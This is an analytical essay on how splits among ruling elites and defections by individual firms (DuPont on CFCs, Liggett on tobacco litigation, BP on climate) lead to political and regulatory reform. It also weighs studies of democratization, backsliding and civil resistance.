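Przeworski's account of insiders watching one another fits this case well, because Zhao moved before enough others were ready to join him. Of the other four members of the party's top committee, only Hu Qili clearly sided with him. Retired leaders, who still had great influence, supported Deng.

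Zhao also had no partner outside the party who could keep a bargain. On 14 May, well-known writers and scholars went to the square and asked the students to leave before the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, arrived on a state visit. The students stayed. They had little reason to trust a promise from Zhao's allies, who couldn't speak for Deng, and no student leader could have ordered everyone home. If they had left, that might have strengthened Zhao's case, although Deng had already decided that the movement threatened party rule.

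A few officers did defect. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and a military court sent him to prison. Other commanders obeyed, and on the night of 3 June soldiers shot their way into the city and killed at least several hundred people. In Spain, Suárez had the support of the King, whom most officers were willing to obey. Zhao had a higher party rank than Suárez had held under Franco, but he couldn't protect the students from the army.

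### Taiwan's ruling party expects to win

Taiwan is a difficult case for the idea that dictators open up only when they are divided and afraid. *The Fourth Wave* describes an older theory in which democracy comes from an uncertain balance of power, where neither side can get what it most wants by force, so both settle for sharing power. In Taiwan, however, the ruling party, the Kuomintang, was far stronger than its opponents.

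Slater and Wong argue in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that authoritarian parties exist to rule and may not much care whether they do it as dictators. Such a party can allow democracy and stay in power if it wins free elections. Taiwan's Kuomintang could point to decades of rapid economic growth, and its organisation reached into most villages. It allowed an opposition party to form in 1986, lifted martial law in 1987 and opened every seat in the legislature to election in 1992. Its leader, Lee Teng-hui, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54 percent of the vote, and the party held the presidency until 2000.

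In the four-player game, this is like the soft-liners valuing democracy with guarantees at 9 instead of 6. They would then open up even without strikes. The political scientist Michael Miller, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), makes a similar point about both kinds of transition. He argues that democratization is most likely when it will change the balance of power least, either because rulers are already weak or because they expect to remain strong.

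A ruling party must be able to judge how strong it is. Taiwan had held local elections since the 1950s, so the Kuomintang had a good idea of how it would do in national ones. Poland's Communists had much less experience of uncertainty. In 1965 they let voters replace some of the candidates for village councils. Przeworski, who helped analyse the results, found that the new candidates had almost the same party affiliations as the old ones, but the leadership still could not tolerate the experiment.

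Taiwan's rulers were also under some pressure. According to Inside Story, Taiwanese nationalists were gaining support and civic groups were pressing harder for reform as the Cold War ended. From about 1990, conservatives in the Kuomintang fought Lee over how far reform should go, so an elite split did affect the later stages. Taiwan is good evidence that a regime can begin to open without a revolutionary threat, but weaker evidence that it can become democratic without opposition or internal disagreement.

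Strong parties don't always open up. Singapore's People's Action Party has a similar record of growth and could probably have won freer elections for decades, but it has kept many restrictions on its opponents. Some confident rulers have misjudged their strength. Mainwaring cites General Hugo Banzer of Bolivia, who did not feel defeated when he started an electoral transition in November 1977 but was out of office within a year.

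### What departing rulers keep

Guarantees can win the old rulers' consent, but they may go on harming the public long after the danger of a coup has passed. Przeworski gives an early example from Sweden, where the Conservatives realised between 1902 and 1907 that they couldn't avoid extending the vote, so they bargained over the election rules. One of them, Bishop Gottfrid Billing, preferred a wider vote with strong safeguards to a narrower one with weak safeguards. The Conservatives got proportional representation, which they hoped would keep the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority.

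The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo studied such bargains across the world since 1800 in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018). They found that about two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under constitutions that the outgoing regimes had written. Typical provisions gave the old elite favourable election rules, appointed seats in the legislature or immunity from prosecution, and required large majorities to change any of this. Democracies with inherited constitutions redistributed less than those that began with new ones. Former dictators protected by such constitutions were less likely to be imprisoned or exiled.

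The constitutions may not be the only cause of this. Rulers strong enough to write the next constitution often have rich supporters, friendly judges and a loyal army, who could limit redistribution under any constitution. Geddes adds that what strong rulers obtain in negotiations may matter only briefly after they leave.

In Chile, the dictatorship's rules limited elected governments for at least 15 years. General Augusto Pinochet lost a plebiscite on his rule in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990, but his 1980 constitution remained in force, with amendments, and he commanded the army until 1998. The centre-left coalition that succeeded him won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate, but another nine senators were appointed, which left the coalition without a majority. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats until a reform of 2005, and Pinochet's system for electing the legislature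 lasted until 2015.

Some of South Africa's guarantees lasted longer than others. Negotiators agreed on an interim constitution, which the last apartheid parliament passed in 1993. It gave any party with at least 5 percent of the seats a right to places in the cabinet until 1999, but the National Party left the government in 1996. The interim constitution also protected private property, at a time when white people owned most of the country's farmland. The permanent constitution of 1996 kept that protection in a form that allows land reform but generally requires the state to compensate owners.

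## What happens when a company breaks with its industry?

A company that breaks with its industry can lose customers, allies and its share of a common legal defence. It may still want a rule that its rivals oppose, usually because the rule would cost them more than it would cost the company.

A company may break with its industry and support a rule because it already meets the standard. London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as theirs. A company may also sell a substitute for the product being restricted. Honeywell and Chemours make alternatives to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), cooling gases that warm the climate, and both supported limits on HFCs, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Divided DC Circuit Panel Sets Back HFC Transition*. Other companies may face lawsuits they can't afford to lose, or may prefer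 one national rule to many local ones. Makers and users of HFCs told the US Environmental Protection Agency that they feared a patchwork of state limits if Washington did nothing, NRDC's *HFC Phasedown Is Good for the Climate & Good for Business* reports. AI companies now make the same argument about state laws.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an American economist, joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle concluded that companies often want protection from competition, new technology and losses. A carefully written rule can provide all three while seeming to serve only the public.

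His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because drinkers then have nowhere else to buy it. The two groups can help pass the same law without meeting.

Such a coalition can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The Baptists mainly want the bars closed. The bootleggers also care about details such as how many police officers look for illegal sales, and they have more reason to keep lobbying after the law passes.

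Yandle supported his theory with examples rather than a systematic test, and he was working for an administration that wanted fewer regulations. The theory helps predict who will support a rule, but a rule that enriches somebody may still be a good one. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### DuPont defends its product, then supports limits

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

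DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But it also argued that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Its customers acted first. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large brands followed. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but most of Europe did not. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, which gave DuPont good reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States.

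When the EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The threat of regulation soon passed, because new scientific reports cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont had spent some $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s. It stopped the research because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

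In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 the company endorsed a worldwide limit on emissions. In its position statement DuPont still denied that current emissions posed any immediate hazard. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

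A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs over roughly a decade and to restrict trade in them with countries that didn't join. DuPont supported the protocol but kept making CFCs. In February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont pledged to phase out CFCs completely.

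### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody discussed how the decision would affect the company's finances in the week it was made. The timing of events in March 1988 supports their account, and McFarland had served on the panel.

Science is a less convincing explanation for DuPont's change of position in 1986, when researchers were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. The company had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait in the 1970s, but now said that it might last for decades and was therefore a reason to limit emissions. Its scientists' forecasts may account for part of this reversal, but its commercial position had also changed.

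The most common CFCs earned little by the mid-1980s, because American producers had lost the spray market and had too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But nobody would buy the substitutes while cheaper CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market by restricting CFCs. Refrigerator buyers would barely notice the increase, because the coolant was a small part of the price.

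Some writers go further and say that the industry already had its substitutes. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) tested the broader claim by counting US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone.

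Patents on the substitutes were rare and roughly flat until 1987. After the protocol, they rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 percent using a statistical method that weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier record. The increase was gradual, over several years, which suggests that companies had not been holding back finished inventions, since they would be expected to patent those as soon as governments signed.

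DuPont apparently knew which molecules to try, but not how to make them cheaply, whether they were toxic or how to redesign the machines that would use them. That knowledge may still have been enough for the company to favour a treaty, if its managers expected to find the answers before their rivals did. Patent counts can't show whether they expected that.

The threat of American regulation explains the timing in 1986 better than the science or the substitutes do. NRDC had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs, and in May 1986 a judge approved a settlement that required the agency to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate them. Colson and Kennedy (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, advised colleagues at the State Department that a decision to do nothing would probably not survive in court. Steed and the Alliance's director had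 already concluded that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Rules for the United States alone would have bound DuPont but not its European competitors, as had happened with sprays, whereas a treaty would bind them all.

Congress added to the pressure in 1988. Pending bills would have made the United States go further than the protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

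### What a quarter of the market could do

Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front, though this is truer of Europe than of America. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont worked to win over its American customers and waited for the Alliance to announce its new position before announcing its own. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted limits, but only ones loose enough for output to keep growing, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

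DuPont's statements carried unusual weight because it was the largest CFC producer. Once it had said that substitutes were about five years away, other companies found it hard to argue that a phase-out was impossible. Customers also had to plan for their main supplier to stop selling CFCs. The head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called DuPont's 1988 pledge "an unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be ready soon.

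DuPont's rivals soon joined it in testing the safety of substitutes, while competing to sell them first. DuPont spent more than $30 million on this research in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

DuPont did not bring about the treaty alone. According to Dugoua, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan overruled members of his own administration to approve the treaty. DuPont's 1988 pledge may also have mattered less than journalists thought. An executive at ICI, DuPont's British rival, said it had been clear for some time that the main CFCs would disappear.

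After that, DuPont and the campaigners began to want different things. DuPont had helped to create the rules, but it could not control how they developed. Some of the first substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with them. Environmental groups wanted many of them banned, and in 1990 Congress set limits on their use. It also taxed the windfall profits that producers stood to make as CFCs became scarce. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to skip the cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

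### Liggett settles alone

Liggett was the fifth-largest American cigarette maker, with about 2 percent of the market. For decades the industry had fought every smoker's lawsuit, whatever the cost, until the plaintiffs gave up or ran out of money. This worked only if every company took part, because each had access to papers that could damage the others. In April 1994 the heads of the tobacco companies swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month Mississippi became the first state to sue the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers.

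Bennett LeBow controlled Liggett through Brooke Group, a holding company in which he owned 56.5 percent of the shares. Brooke was deep in debt and barely breaking even. Dahiya and Yermack (1999), in *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*, argue that this made it rational for him to gamble. If he failed, Brooke's lenders would bear most of the loss, and if he succeeded, he would receive more than half of the shareholders' gain. He also had little to gain from the common defence, which mainly protected the profits of much larger companies.

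In March 1996 LeBow settled a class action by smokers and claims by five states. Liggett promised them a small share of its profits for up to 25 years and said it would help the states investigate its competitors. LeBow was also trying to take over RJR Nabisco, a far larger tobacco and food company, and the settlement would have covered both companies if they merged. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit*, law professor John Coffee said LeBow had become "the first and only defector" because of the takeover battle. RJR's shareholders did not want him, and he conceded defeat in April.

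A year later LeBow again feared for his company's survival. On 20 March 1997 he settled with 22 states, and this time he gave up much more. Liggett admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and that some tobacco marketing had targeted minors. It agreed to state on every packet that smoking is addictive, and to hand over internal documents. According to news reports summarised by The Spokesman-Review, these included its lawyers' notes from about 30 years of meetings with other companies' lawyers. Philip Morris, the market leader, had been paying part of Liggett's legal bills. It now obtained a temporary court order blocking the documents' release, according to The Independent.

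Liggett gave up very little money. It owed the states up to $25 million at the start and then a quarter of its pre-tax income for 25 years. But it lost $14.6 million before tax in 1996, so a quarter of that year's income would have been nothing, as Frontline's *1996 - Liggett* points out.

### How much Liggett added to the 1998 settlement

Investors thought Liggett's defection mattered. The other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in market value in the two days after its first settlement. Within two weeks, RJR's chief executive said for the first time that he would be interested in a "resolution" of the industry's legal disputes. In June 1997, three months after Liggett's second settlement, the large companies offered to pay about $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for some protection from lawsuits. That deal needed an Act of Congress and collapsed when legislators made the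 terms harsher. In November 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing.

The states had plenty of other evidence by then. Internal papers from another company, Brown & Williamson, had leaked in 1994, and in August 1996 a Florida jury awarded a plaintiff $750,000 after seeing them. Minnesota's lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages from the industry, according to their own firm's account, Ciresi Conlin's *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections* describes a selection of these papers as the foundation of the litigation that led to the 1998 settlement.

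Liggett's documents were therefore probably not decisive, although notes of the companies' private meetings would have been hard to get from anyone else. Liggett's example may have mattered more. Only a handful of states had sued when LeBow first settled, but 39 had by the end of June 1997. Some would have sued anyway, but after his admissions the states could point to a cigarette maker that agreed with them. He probably made the negotiations start sooner. By 1998, when Minnesota alone won $6.5 billion, the claims against the industry had grown so large that the other companies would have had strong reasons to negotiate even if he had not settled.

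LeBow did very well out of breaking with the industry. His earlier deals let Liggett pay less per packet than its rivals and market its cigarettes more freely, and the states would not sign the 1998 settlement until he gave up these advantages. Philip Morris paid Brooke $300 million for three brands that together had 0.18 percent of the market. A dollar invested in Brooke in August 1995 was worth $4.35 by September 1999, compared with $1.71 for a dollar invested in Philip Morris.

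He nearly gained even more. A 1998 Senate bill to reduce smoking would have taxed cigarettes at $1.10 a packet but exempted companies with less than 3 percent of the market. Brooke would have been able to sell cigarettes without the tax, an advantage that could have been worth $600 million a year and that Yandle might have predicted.

### BP "leaves the church"

In May 1997 John Browne, the chief executive of BP, said in a speech at Stanford University that the oil industry should take climate change seriously. He argued that the time to consider policy was before anyone had conclusively proved the link between greenhouse gases and climate change (Browne, 1997, *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says*). Browne later recalled that other chief executives asked whether he had "lost the plot" and that the American Petroleum Institute accused BP of "leaving the church"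 (Browne, 2013, *A fractured future*).

At about the same time, BP left the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of companies that opposed early cuts in emissions. Shell, Ford and others followed over the next few years, and the coalition closed in 2002. DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for Action on Climate Change* (2015) says that Browne's speech eventually ensured the coalition's demise. But by 2002 its members hardly needed it. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited only rich countries' emissions, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which was such a treaty.

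BP had no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. It invested in solar power but still earned nearly all its money from oil and gas, so a strict climate law would have threatened its main business without giving it a more profitable one.

### The climate bill of 2009

In January 2007 ten companies, including BP, DuPont and General Electric, joined four environmental groups to form the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They asked Congress for a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed such a bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favor. To win over utilities and manufacturers, its sponsors had agreed to give away most of the permits in the early years. Democratic leaders in the Senate, where supporters needed 60 votes to end a filibuster, gave up on the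 legislation in July 2010 without holding a vote.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the bill's failure on USCAP's strategy, which she thought had concentrated on making deals in Congress and neglected to organise public support. USCAP's corporate members were supposed to bring in Republican votes, but those votes never came. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains that the bill needed them because Democrats from states with coal, oil and gas reliably oppose limits on carbon. Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign for health reform, which had invested in a wider coalition and narrowly succeeded in the same Congress. She favoured policies that could attract broader support, such as "cap and dividend", which would charge for permits and return the money to the public.

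Others thought USCAP had been unlucky. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argues that the bill would have passed without the filibuster or the recession, and that everyone would then have praised the partnership as clever. An economist's Legal Planet post, *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), reports that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising. He and his colleagues also found that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts don't vote for carbon regulation.

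Health reform passed despite the same recession and Senate rules, so these can't fully explain why climate legislation failed. But health reform didn't threaten any state's main industry. A bigger climate movement would have had to win support in places like West Virginia, where coal mining was a large employer, and Skocpol's comparison can't show that it could have.

USCAP's companies were also only partly committed. BP and another member, ConocoPhillips, still belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the bill in August 2009. Both companies and the machinery maker Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010, while senators were still trying to write their own version of the bill.

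### What made the difference

None of these companies sacrificed much. DuPont gave up a product with $600 million in annual sales but low profits, and expected to earn more from the replacements. Liggett gave up its secrets and its place in the industry's common defence, but little cash. USCAP's members would have given up something only if a law passed.

But some defections were harder to reverse than others. Liggett could not take back its admissions, or the documents once the states had them. DuPont could in theory have gone back on its 1988 pledge, but by then its customers were planning to do without CFCs. BP and ConocoPhillips could leave USCAP just by announcing it.

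The defectors' rivals also depended on them to different degrees. Other cigarette makers could easily have supplied Liggett's customers, but they could not maintain a united legal defence without Liggett. Liggett, with 2 percent of its market, therefore did more damage to its industry's position than BP, one of the world's largest oil companies. After BP's speech, other oil and coal companies could keep selling fuel and lobbying against limits much as before. DuPont's competitors could have made more CFCs for a while, but they would have been investing in a product that the market leader expected governments to restrict.

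DuPont and Liggett also acted when someone else could already impose a rule. Governments had signed a framework agreement on ozone in 1985, and the EPA faced a court deadline. The states were already suing the tobacco companies, and their 1998 settlement needed no vote in Congress, unlike the failed 1997 deal. USCAP had no similar way around the Senate. Maxwell and Briscoe had warned in 1997 that the ozone treaty would be a poor model for climate policy. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many users, but the cost of preventing climate change would fall heavily on a few industries, which would have good reason to fight.

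## How often do elite splits lead to reform?

Historians of reform usually start from a reform and look back for its causes. They often find a split among the powerful, as in Britain in 1832 or Spain in 1976. This approach creates selection bias because it tends to miss splits that didn't lead to reform, and a government that quietly purges its dissenters may leave few records of a split. Someone could examine 20 successful reforms, find a split before every one, and still not know whether splits usually work, because another 180 splits might have failed.

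To estimate how often elite splits lead to reform, researchers can start with the splits and count what followed. Del Río and Higashijima did this for dictatorships with ruling parties, and believed their study was the first to do so across many countries.

### What followed 138 divisions

Their data come from V-Party, a database that rates political parties at each election between 1970 and 2020. They counted a ruling party as divided if its leaders showed "visible and major disagreements over party strategies". They found such divisions at 138 elections, and some liberalisation followed 40 percent of those elections.

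That percentage means little without a comparison with united ruling parties. If 40 percent of them had liberalised too, splits would have made no difference. It is also a percentage of elections rather than parties, so a party that quarrelled through three elections could be counted three times. Quarrels over strategy don't always lead anyone to leave the party, and departures may do more damage. *Elite Rupture Institutionalized*, which covers 1945 to 2020, finds that defectors who form their own parties weaken the ruling party and make it easier for the opposition to work together.

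To test whether splits have an effect of their own, del Río and Higashijima used panel matching, comparing regimes whose ruling party was united one year and divided the next with regimes that had the same record of unity and division over the previous four years but stayed united. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the divided regimes in several respects, including earlier levels of democracy, income and economic growth, and how the ruling party had come to power.

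Suppose a country scores 0.30 for democracy before its ruling party splits and 0.36 three years later. If similar countries with united parties rose from 0.30 to 0.33 over the same period, the method's estimate of the split's effect is 0.03, half of the country's improvement.

Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines free speech, free association, the right to vote, clean elections and whether voters choose the people in office. A split raised it by 0.016 at first and by an average of 0.029 over the next three years. Del Río and Higashijima call this substantial because the score's standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, is only 0.07. But it is small compared with a transition to democracy. One definition of democratization in Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* requires the same score to rise by 0.3 within three years, about ten times as much. The average probably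 combines a few large openings with many splits that changed nothing.

### Parties that fought their way to power

The effect depended on the ruling party's history. It was about twice the average for parties that had not come out of a revolution or a struggle for independence. For parties that had, del Río and Higashijima could not distinguish the effect from zero. These parties still divided, accounting for 59 of the 129 divisions that the two researchers sorted by party origin.

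Their explanation is that a party that wins power by fighting often builds the army as it goes, gives the top posts to old comrades and destroys rival organisations. A later dissenter then has few allies to join, and the soldiers are likely to obey orders. China in 1989 fits this description well. After a split, such governments tended to obstruct opposition parties more and use more violence over the next four years. They also became more likely to appoint senior officers to the ministries that control the army and police. Del Río and Higashijima tested whether charismatic leaders or strong local party branches could explain the pattern instead, and found no support for either.

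This part of the study is less secure than the general result. The "violent" category includes parties that began as non-revolutionary independence movements, some of which may have done little fighting. The comparison is also mostly between different countries, because only 16 of the 110 countries that had experienced authoritarian rule had ruling parties with more than one kind of origin. Countries that had revolutions may differ from the others in ways the data don't capture.

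The version that *Comparative Political Studies* published in 2025 makes a weaker claim. According to PoliSciData's *Why Some Elite Splits Fail to Trigger Democratization*, the effect is "significantly reduced" for parties that grew out of "national struggles". This is also the safer reading of the 2022 estimates, because an effect that researchers can't distinguish from zero may still be small and positive.

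### Do splits weaken regimes, or do weak regimes split?

Insiders are most likely to turn on a regime that is already weak and may be about to change anyway. When it is, the coming change causes the split, which is reverse causation.

Matching accounts for weakness that shows up in the data before a split. If a regime had been liberalising for several years before its party split, the method compares it with united regimes that were on a similar path. Del Río and Higashijima also allowed for the age of each regime, since young ones are often fragile. But a minister may know that the president is ill or has lost the generals' support, so two regimes can look identical in the data even though insiders in one of them know it is about to fall.

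The dates are also imprecise. V-Party rates a party's unity only at elections, and del Río and Higashijima carried each rating forward until the next one. A party that split midway between elections could still count as united for another two years. If the regime began to open in the meantime, the data would show the opening before the split. Experts who rate a party years later may also be more likely to call it divided if they know its regime collapsed.

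Another difficulty is that one event can cause both the split and the reform. A recession, for example, leaves a ruler with less money to share among supporters and gives the public more reason to protest. The study matched regimes on income and on average growth over five years, and accounted for political change in neighbouring countries. It also adjusted for year and region, which should capture shocks such as the fall of the Soviet Union.

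Del Río and Higashijima do not list protest among the characteristics they use for matching, although it may be the most important common cause of splits and reform. South Africa's township revolt, for example, helped to divide business from the government and also put pressure on the government directly. If protests both divide a regime and win concessions from it, the estimated effect of splits will include some of the effect of protest, and the true effect of splits could be smaller than 0.029.

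A split can still matter when it has an earlier cause. Del Río writes in *Economic crisis and democratization* that scholars regard defections as the main way economic crises lead to democracy, but that nobody had tested this across countries. He set out to test it using the careers of more than 28,000 politicians in 18 dictatorships that held elections. If the scholars are right, a crisis would do much less to bring about reform in a country whose elite held together.

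### Splits that rulers caused by mistake

Treisman worked in the opposite direction, starting from successful openings. He began with 316 episodes since 1800 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization, then dropped 46 that involved no identifiable democratic reform. He wrote a history of each of the remaining 270 and judged whether the rulers had made a mistake, meaning they had passed up a feasible course that offered them better odds. Mistakes probably contributed to 67 to 85 percent of the openings, depending on the definition of democratization.

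Many of these mistakes split the elite. Rulers needlessly alienated or divided their civilian supporters in 12 to 22 percent of cases, and alienated the army or security services in 19 to 30 percent. Juan Perón won power in Argentina in 1946 with the Catholic Church's active support, then provoked a conflict with the bishops in 1955 that briefly united his enemies against him. The defections that helped Kenya's opposition win in 2002 began when President Daniel arap Moi passed over senior figures in his own party to back the untested Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor.

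In another 7 to 12 percent of cases, the ruling group promoted someone who turned out to favour reform or to be bad at resisting it. Treisman includes Spain because Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir and allowed Adolfo Suárez to rise. Suárez and the King then chose to reform, so a mistake by one ruler can allow the next to make a bargain.

Hindsight could bias a study like this, since almost any ruler who lost power can seem to have missed a better option. Treisman recorded doubtful cases as unclear, and rejected about 7 percent of the supposed mistakes because avoiding them might have required changing too much earlier history. He also had a research assistant code 14 episodes without seeing his results. Both classified 12 of the 14 as democratization by mistake.

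These checks don't remove the selection problem. Treisman studied only openings that happened, and dictators who stayed in power may have made just as many mistakes. He makes no general causal claims. His figures also can't test O'Donnell and Schmitter's statement that every transition begins with a split, because he counted only splits that a ruler could have avoided.

These cases suggest that reformers often gained allies in ways they could not have planned. Moi's colleagues left because he had blocked their careers, and the opposition benefited because it was ready to work with them. Popular mobilisation preceded 75 to 84 percent of the openings, so in most cases rulers blundered while facing some organised pressure from outside the regime.

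### Refusing and speaking out

Elected governments can also become less democratic, usually because a leader weakens the courts, press or elections that are supposed to restrain him. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. In *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, Pinckney and Trilling (2025) studied how campaigners tried to stop it and how people in four kinds of pillars of support acted. Pillars of support are powerful institutions whose cooperation a government relies on, such as armies, churches and civil services.

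Pinckney and Trilling drew a random sample of periods of democratic backsliding, so their data include failures as well as famous successes. They found that civil resistance, such as protests, strikes and boycotts, was associated with protecting democracy but succeeded less often than it does against dictatorships. Campaigners were most effective at changing a pillar's loyalty through quiet diplomacy and relationship-building. People inside a pillar who had turned against the government were particularly successful when they refused to cooperate with it.

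In the 2024 version of the study, the pillar reportedly moved towards democracy about 39 percent of the time when campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach. When they relied mainly on public pressure, the results were worse than where there was no campaign at all. Noncooperation by people inside the pillars succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for verbal protest. Verbal and physical protest combined was the most common response, at 57 percent of the 293 actions recorded, and among the least successful.

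However, changes of loyalty were rare, so some of these percentages come from small samples, and the study shows only correlations. Campaigners are more likely to try a private conversation with a bishop who seems sympathetic, and to march outside the offices of one who won't see them, so outreach could have the better record even if it persuaded nobody. Similarly, officials may refuse orders mainly when they think the government is losing. An official who speaks out against a secure government may fail because the government is secure, and refusing orders might have failed too.

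Public protest can also make private outreach more effective. Pinckney and Trilling illustrate their findings with Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, when crowds filled central Kyiv after a fraudulent presidential election. On 25 November, Natalia Dmytruk, a sign-language interpreter on state television, ignored the script and told deaf viewers that the official result was false. Journalists at the station had also been rebelling against orders to broadcast the government's version of events. The Supreme Court annulled the result in December, and the opposition candidate won the repeat election. The journalists' refusal deprived the government of coverage it needed, but they took that risk while hundreds of thousands of people were protesting in the streets.

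### When soldiers stop obeying

The best-known figures on defection come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argued that peaceful campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers are less willing to attack a large and varied crowd that isn't threatening them. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when many soldiers or police stopped supporting the government.

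Their list contains campaigns that grew large enough for historians to notice, so it may omit many that the police broke up at the start. Omitting those would again be selection bias and would make the success rates too high.

Later work has also complicated the claim about soldiers. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) call the evidence that nonviolence increases defection "limited and mixed", partly because researchers had lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. When they examined each kind separately, they found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, to criticise the government or support the campaign aloud, and to stop backing the regime. Desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns. A peaceful movement can therefore hope that soldiers will stand aside, as they did in Egypt in 2011, but has less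 reason to expect them to join it.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since Chenoweth and Stephan collected their data. Chenoweth reported in the Journal of Democracy in 2020 that 65 percent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent since 2010. Violent revolutions did even worse. Governments may have become better at preventing defections, so the decline doesn't show that defections matter less than they used to.

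Elected governments that turn authoritarian are also hard to stop. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes of backsliding between 1900 and 2019, in which nearly 70 percent of the countries ended up under authoritarian rule. Most countries that lost their democracy later regained it, especially in the past 30 years, so a campaign that fails to save a democracy may still help to restore it.

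Repression is only part of the reason. Cebul (2025) points out in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* that leaders who erode democracy are often popular, and that few voters in a polarised country will cross party lines to oppose them. Campaigners usually have to win an election in the end, which means working with opposition parties they may distrust. Movements have delayed or reversed the damage in countries including Ecuador, Slovakia and South Korea, but failed or struggled in Nicaragua and Venezuela. An insider who breaks with an unpopular dictator may be joining a majority, but one who breaks with a popular elected leader may lose most of their own supporters.

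### From governments to industries

None of these studies can provide a success rate for companies that break with their industry, because that would require a list that included the forgotten ones. DuPont's and Liggett's breaks are well known partly because a treaty and a legal settlement followed, and BP's partly because it was one of the world's largest oil companies.

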